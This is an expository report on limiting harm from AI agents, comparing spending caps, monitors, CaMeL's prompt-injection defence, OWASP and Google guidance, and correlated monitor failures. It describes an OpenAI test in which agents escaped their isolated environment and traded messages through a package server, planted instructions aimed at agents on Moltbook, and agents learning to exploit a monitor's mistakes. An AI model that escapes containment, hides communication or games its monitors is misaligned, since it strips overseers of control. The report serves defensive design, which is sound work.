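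OpenAI could also have limited how long agents reasoned about tasks that no model had ever solved. These made up 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board the longer they were allowed to reason, so a lower limit for those 198 tasks would probably have kept many agents off it. However, OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, and a limit might have hidden a solution that needed more time.

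A rule that halted the test after any security alert until somebody approved a restart would have stopped the agents on 27 June. But the shutdown on 5 July suggests that a short halt would only have delayed the break-in. OpenAI restarted the tests two days later with a new server, but the research model retained what it had learned in training, when the earlier message board and internet access were available.

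## How layered designs divide the work between caps and monitors

Knight's staff saw the unwanted positions building as the market opened, but no enforced limit contained the losses. At OpenAI, the isolation failed, and an early alert did not lead to a halt. Most published designs for securing agents combine caps with monitoring, so that one can limit the harm if the other fails.

### What only detection can do

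A cap doesn't show whether the action it blocked was malicious or legitimate. When the purchasing company's gateway refuses a sixth payment of €400 to the false supplier, the refusal looks the same as one for an honest order of €2,400, so someone still has to investigate.

Detection is also the only way to end slow misuse that stays within a daily limit. The false supplier never delivers anything, so the company can find it by comparing payments with deliveries. If the company does this once a week and stops paying immediately, the supplier collects at most seven daily limits, or €14,000. Without a daily limit, two departments stuck in the payment loop would lose the same amount in 35 minutes, even if the company made the weekly comparison. The loss depends on how fast money can leave and for how long, so the company needs both controls to keep it small.

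A company can only cap the channels it knows about. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a server meant for software packages, and staff learned of the channel by noticing the messages. Other misuse is easier to see across many organisations than within one. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment that documented 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Sixty were duplicate posts by one author. A company whose agent read one of these posts might notice only an odd request to an outside service, but the duplicates would stand out to someone monitoring the whole platform.

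Removing the cause requires records. Reid and colleagues give three reasons why investigators may fail to trace an outcome to an agent. The records may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to identify even in complete records, or there may be no decisive step because many reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. Taint tracing helps by tagging each piece of data with its origin and keeping the tag as agents pass the data on. The purchasing company could use these tags to find the web page behind the false supplier and every other record that came from that page.

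The same records help the company choose which backup to restore. If the false supplier was added to the file on Tuesday and the company restores Wednesday's copy, the false supplier comes back. If it restores last month's copy to be safe, it loses a month of legitimate changes.

Monitoring also supplies the data for setting caps. If new suppliers in the payment log receive more than €1,800 on only one day in a hundred, a limit of €2,000 will rarely block an honest order. But the log may include undetected misuse. A false supplier that had collected €5,000 a day for a month would make €5,000 look normal, so the company should check past payments before basing a limit on them.

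### The case for putting detection first

Some well-known writers on computer security would put more effort into detection than prevention. In *Secrets and Lies* (2000), Bruce Schneier argued that preventive products always have flaws and nobody can foresee all of them, so organisations need to detect and respond to attacks. One of his examples is a safe. Safes are rated by how long they resist a skilled burglar with particular tools, and a thirty-minute safe is of little use unless an alarm brings guards within that time.

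The computer scientist Butler Lampson argued in *Computer Security in the Real World* (2004) that security outside computing depends more on police than on locks. Most door locks are easy to break, but burglars fear being caught. Lampson later called the equivalent approach for computers retroactive security. It deals only with what has happened, whereas access controls must anticipate everything that might happen, and they get in the way of honest users. He also noted that the financial system relies more on reversing bad transactions than on vaults.

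Schneier's point about unforeseen flaws fits the OpenAI case well, since the agents found ways out of an environment that was supposed to contain them. Lampson's argument is harder to apply to agents. Reid and colleagues note that deterrents such as dismissal and liability do not apply to them. Punishment may deter an attacker or make an owner more careful, but it won't stop a model that is stuck in a loop. Reversing transactions can undo some payments but not the leak of a customer list.

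The safe also illustrates Schwartau's condition that protection has to outlast detection and response. An agent with valid credentials meets no resistance, but a cap can take the place of the safe by limiting the loss until someone responds. Schneier's objection applies less to a cap than to a product that has to recognise attacks, because the cap's designers need to foresee only what an attack would use up, such as money or messages. They can still overlook a channel or make a mistake in the software that enforces the cap.

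Schneier and Lampson therefore make a strong case against relying on prevention alone, but they do not show that an alert is enough when the response is slow and the loss has no upper limit.

### What the published designs rely on

A layer's name often doesn't show whether its controls work when nobody recognises an attack. Tomašev and colleagues propose a market for agents with four layers: market design, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. They call market design the primary layer, and its controls work in quite different ways.

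One of these controls divides the market into sections with restricted communication. An agent that runs code could not directly call an agent with access to data, and would have to use a monitored gateway. This restriction applies whether or not anyone suspects the agent. The same layer contains "dynamic capability caps", which restrict an agent when automatic monitoring detects, for example, that it is creating new agents unusually fast. Despite the name, these are closer to circuit breakers, because they take effect only after monitoring detects a problem.

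Tomašev and colleagues also suggest requiring an agent to deposit a bond before it takes on high-consequence tasks. The agent forfeits this deposit only if an independent AI overseer verifies malicious or negligent behaviour. The bond covers losses only up to its value, so if an agent deposited €5,000 and caused a loss of €18,000, the victim would still be €13,000 short. Insurance, which belongs to the regulatory layer, could cover more.

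OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, published a top ten for agents in December 2025. One item, ASI08, concerns cascading failures, according to Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025). Henderson and Nagpal's *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, an early draft of the item, includes hallucinations as well as malicious inputs among the possible causes, so the item also covers failures that no attacker caused.

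The security vendor PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08* summarises the measures for containing cascading failures. Isolation boundaries and credentials issued for a single task limit an agent without having to detect a problem. A circuit breaker between the agent that plans and the agent that acts needs a measurable sign of trouble before it trips. Tamper-evident logs help investigators afterwards. The OWASP list also includes the principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as granting agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. This can be stricter than limiting permissions. The purchasing company's planner needs permission to place orders, but it doesn't need the freedom to repeat a failed order indefinitely.

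In *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, Díaz and Olive (2025) recommend combining deterministic controls, which follow fixed rules, with defences that use a model's reasoning. Google Cloud explains that in the deterministic layer, software outside the agent enforces policies while the agent runs. Google's tutorial *Build a Secure Agent with Model Armor and Identity* also puts access control and hard limits in this layer.

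Fixed rules and models have complementary weaknesses. A rule that refuses payments above €2,000 does so however persuasive the request is, but it can't identify a suspicious €400 payment. A model might flag that payment because the supplier has no history and an address in an unlikely place, but a well-written invoice might also lead it to approve the payment. Either method can block an action before it takes effect or only send an alert. Google calls its framework aspirational, so it shows what the company recommends, not how well the combination works.

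Google Cloud also distinguishes an agent's agency (the power it has) from its scope (where it can use that power). For example, the narrower tokens that Railway offered PocketOS limited scope but not agency.

Government guidance on agents also combines limits with oversight. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026) asks organisations to limit agents' autonomy and access to tools and data in advance, and to define checkpoints where a person must approve an action. Australia's cyber security agency and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* the same year. Reid and colleagues recommend both documents as guidance on single agents, which organisations need before they address failures of whole systems. A company could limit each of its 100 agents correctly and still have no limit on their combined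 spending.

### Why one limit can be both prevention and recovery

Reid and colleagues sort controls into four classes: prevention, recovery, assurance activities and foundational controls. Assurance activities test whether the other controls work. Foundational controls, such as identity systems and logs, are those on which the others depend. Their report puts similar limits in different classes.

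| Limit | Class | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas on a shared resource | Prevention | Agents together exhaust the resource |
| Caps on sub-agents and resource use | Recovery | Sub-agents keep running after the agent in charge has stopped |
| Few permissions for an agent that meets unknown outsiders | Prevention | The agent causes serious harm |
| Few permissions for an agent that reads others' messages | Recovery | A hostile instruction has already compromised the agent |

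Whether a cap counts as prevention depends on how the failure is defined. Suppose a company's gateway limits its agents to 1,000 calls a day to a paid service. If the failure is that the agents use up the day's credit before noon, the limit prevents it, but the same limit only reduces the damage if the failure is that forgotten sub-agents are still running.

The question doesn't arise in other designs because they use different categories. Tomašev and colleagues would put a fixed spending limit under market design, while Google would put it in the deterministic layer. An organisation that compares these schemes by their headings could easily count one limit twice, or conclude that it has no prevention when it has several good caps. It is more useful to ask when a control acts and whether someone or something has to recognise the problem first.

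The assurance class includes a kind of test that Knight apparently never ran on its limits. Reid and colleagues recommend deliberately introducing faults, such as delayed responses or unavailable sub-agents, and measuring whether the system contains them. For example, the purchasing company could switch off its gateway's counter and check that the gateway refuses new payments.

### What a strict preventive design costs

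*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, one of the strictest designs for agents. A prompt injection is a hostile instruction in material that an agent reads. CaMeL limits what such an instruction can do, without having to detect it.

A planning model receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program. A separate model without access to tools extracts information from untrusted material such as e-mails and web pages. Conventional software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks each use of a tool against security policies. Reid and colleagues call this approach "plan-as-code" and list it as one way to prevent one person's data from leaking to another.

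Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with tasks in areas such as e-mail, banking and travel. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for a system without the defence, so the restrictions reduced the number of completed tasks by about one twelfth. The first version of the paper, from three months earlier, reported 67% for CaMeL, so the size of the reduction depends on the details of the setup.

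Whether the restrictions justify a failure rate seven percentage points higher depends on the expected losses from attacks. Suppose a company gives its agents 1,000 tasks a day and each failed task costs €5 in staff time. The restrictions cause 70 more failures a day, which cost €350. They save money if they prevent an €18,000 loss at least once every 51 days. A company that expects such an attack once in ten years would do better with a cheaper measure.

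CaMeL guarantees that untrusted material cannot add steps to the program or send data to a recipient that the policies forbid, even if it misleads the model that reads it. But the material can still supply false information. If the purchasing company's program is to find a supplier and pay it, the program treats the false supplier's account number like any other value from a web page. CaMeL would block the payment only if a policy required account numbers to come from an approved source. Someone has to write and maintain these policies, and the guarantee holds only if the software enforcing them has no serious errors.

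The benchmark does not measure the value a company loses when it never gives a task to an agent. Reid and colleagues describe risk assessors who refuse to approve a general-purpose agent because nobody can list everything it might do. Companies usually respond by restricting the agent until it fits a conventional assessment, which leaves mostly narrow, procedural tasks. The value lost this way is unknown and could be far more than 7%.

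### A layered design for the purchasing company

The purchasing company can get useful protection from simpler controls. For example, it can treat a supplier as new until the warehouse confirms a delivery, and again whenever the supplier's bank details change. It can pay new suppliers from a separate bank account that holds €20,000 and has no overdraft, and refill that account only after the weekly comparison of payments with deliveries.

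| Control | Harm it limits | Time before it acts | Owner | What remains if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee confirms new bank details by phone | Any payment to a false supplier | None, but honest suppliers wait up to a day | Purchasing manager | The hold, the freeze and the daily limit |
| The gateway holds each payment to a new supplier for an hour | Payments ordered in the hour before a halt | None | Finance department | The daily limit |
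| The gateway freezes a new supplier after three unconfirmed orders | Repeated orders | 4 minutes at the earlier pace | Security team | The daily limit |
| The gateway pays each new supplier at most €2,000 a day | Daily loss to one false supplier | None | Finance director | The balance of the separate account |
| The bank pays new suppliers only from the separate account | Total loss between two weekly checks | None | Treasurer | The company's main account is exposed |
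| An accountant compares payments with deliveries | Slow misuse within the daily limit | Up to 7 days | Accounts department | The account runs dry if nobody refills it |
| The three agents have no access to customer files | A leak of the customer list | None | IT department | No other control here limits the leak |

Suppose the employee calls a number that the fraudster supplied and approves the false supplier. The planner places orders at 9:00, 9:02 and 9:04, and the third unconfirmed order triggers the freeze. All three payments are still on hold, so the company loses nothing if the freeze also cancels queued payments.

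A more careful fraudster sends false order confirmations. The planner then does not repeat its orders, so the freeze never triggers and each payment goes out after an hour. The company can lose up to €2,000 a day until the weekly comparison, or €14,000 in total. Ten false suppliers could collect €20,000 on the first day, but the account would then be empty.

In the worst case, the gateway fails and lets every payment through. The hold, the freeze and the daily limit all stop working because they run in the same software. With both departments in the loop, €400 leaves every minute, and the account is empty after 50 minutes. The bank still refuses the next payment, so the loss stops at €20,000. The company should therefore choose a balance it could afford to lose, and use the other controls to make that loss unlikely.

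A patient fraudster could still get around the limits by delivering one box of pens, because the supplier would then no longer count as new. After that, only the weekly comparison would reveal payments for goods that never arrive, and only if it also covers established suppliers.

The design adds little work because the company needs only two or three new suppliers a month. If it needed fifty a day, the phone calls would require extra staff. Dividing the controls among several owners also takes some coordination, but it follows a principle that Reid and colleagues borrow from ordinary companies: nobody should be able to both initiate and approve a consequential action.

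### Layers that fail together

Tomašev and colleagues expect their layers to provide robust protection if the layers' failure modes are largely uncorrelated. The gateway in the example obviously violates this condition, and shared models, credentials and logs can violate it less visibly.

Suppose a company has two monitors, each of which misses 10% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. But suppose the monitors use the same model, and 5% of harmful actions look harmless to it in either role. The chance that all of n monitors miss an action is then

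q + (1 − q) × mⁿ,

where q is the share of actions that they all miss for the same reason and m is the chance that any one of them misses one of the other actions. Here q is 5% and m is about 5.3%, which gives each monitor its overall miss rate of 10%. Two monitors together miss about 5.3% of harmful actions, five times as many as independent ones would. A third monitor reduces this only to about 5.0%.

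Language models appear to share errors. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and others of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four possible answers, chance alone would produce about 33%. The study didn't measure how often two monitors would miss the same attack, but it is a good reason not to estimate this by multiplying their miss rates.

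Using models from different developers should help, though the agents in the AI Village came from several companies and still accepted the invented contact list. Training can also weaken a monitor, because agents rewarded for getting good scores from it may learn to exploit its mistakes. A spending limit doesn't have these weaknesses.

Credentials are another common point of failure. If the payment agent's key also opens the gateway's settings, anyone who controls the agent can make payments and raise the limit. If ten agents share one key, staff cannot revoke it for one agent without stopping the other nine, so they may hesitate to revoke it when they should. They also can't tell from the log which of the ten made a payment.

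Google recommends giving each agent a separate account and a private signing key that never leaves a protected hardware module. An attacker who takes over a refund agent then can't copy its key, and staff can revoke that agent's access without affecting the others. Until staff revoke it, the attacker can still use the module to sign false refunds, so the company also needs a limit on the refunds the agent may sign.

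A fault in a shared log can disable a cap and a monitor at once. If the gateway and the monitor both rely on the same log of payments, and the log falls an hour behind, the gateway allows too many payments and the monitor raises no alert. Tomašev and colleagues want each log entry to contain a digital fingerprint of earlier ones, so that later tampering becomes visible. Such a log can still contain false entries or omit payments. Similarly, Reid and colleagues point out that a signed record commits a company to its account of an action but does not prove that the action took place. The purchasing company's weekly comparison should therefore use bank statements and warehouse records, which don't depend on the gateway's log.

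### Caps when agents belong to different organisations

Reid and colleagues use the term "federated governance" for systems in which several organisations accept common rules, as in a marketplace with terms of participation. Each organisation still controls its own agents, but only the marketplace operator can limit what all of them do there.

Voluntary limits are unlikely to be enough. Reid and colleagues cite GovSim, a set of simulations by Piatti and others in which language models shared renewable resources such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the models quickly exhausted the resource in most rounds, although they could have used it sustainably. A company that limits its own agents leaves more for its competitors, who may take it. Tomašev and colleagues see a similar risk with safety checks, which make careful agents slower and more expensive than careless ones. The operator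 can remove this disadvantage by enforcing the same quota for everyone.

The operator could charge for activity instead of limiting it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest very small taxes on interactions between agents to discourage floods of messages, though they acknowledge drawbacks. A tax limits only those who mind paying it, and a one-cent tax on each of the 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged would have totaled €700.

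On the open internet, nobody can impose a quota on all agents, and owners can easily evade a limit per agent by creating more agents. Moltbook had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. A limit of €100 per agent would allow the average owner €8,800. The limit therefore has to apply to the owner, which requires a reliable way to link agents to people or companies. Reid and colleagues report that the technical standards for this are mature but that no widely trusted organisation issues the credentials.

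Whoever controls a resource can still limit how much anyone uses it, as the purchasing company does with its own bank account. A database operator can limit how many records any visitor may read. Banks and card companies are well placed to do this for payments. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop, its bank and the card issuer recognise that an agent made a purchase. An issuer could use this to set a lower limit for agents than for the cardholder. An agent could avoid that lower limit by entering the card details as a person would, but the card's ordinary limit would still apply because it covers every purchase.
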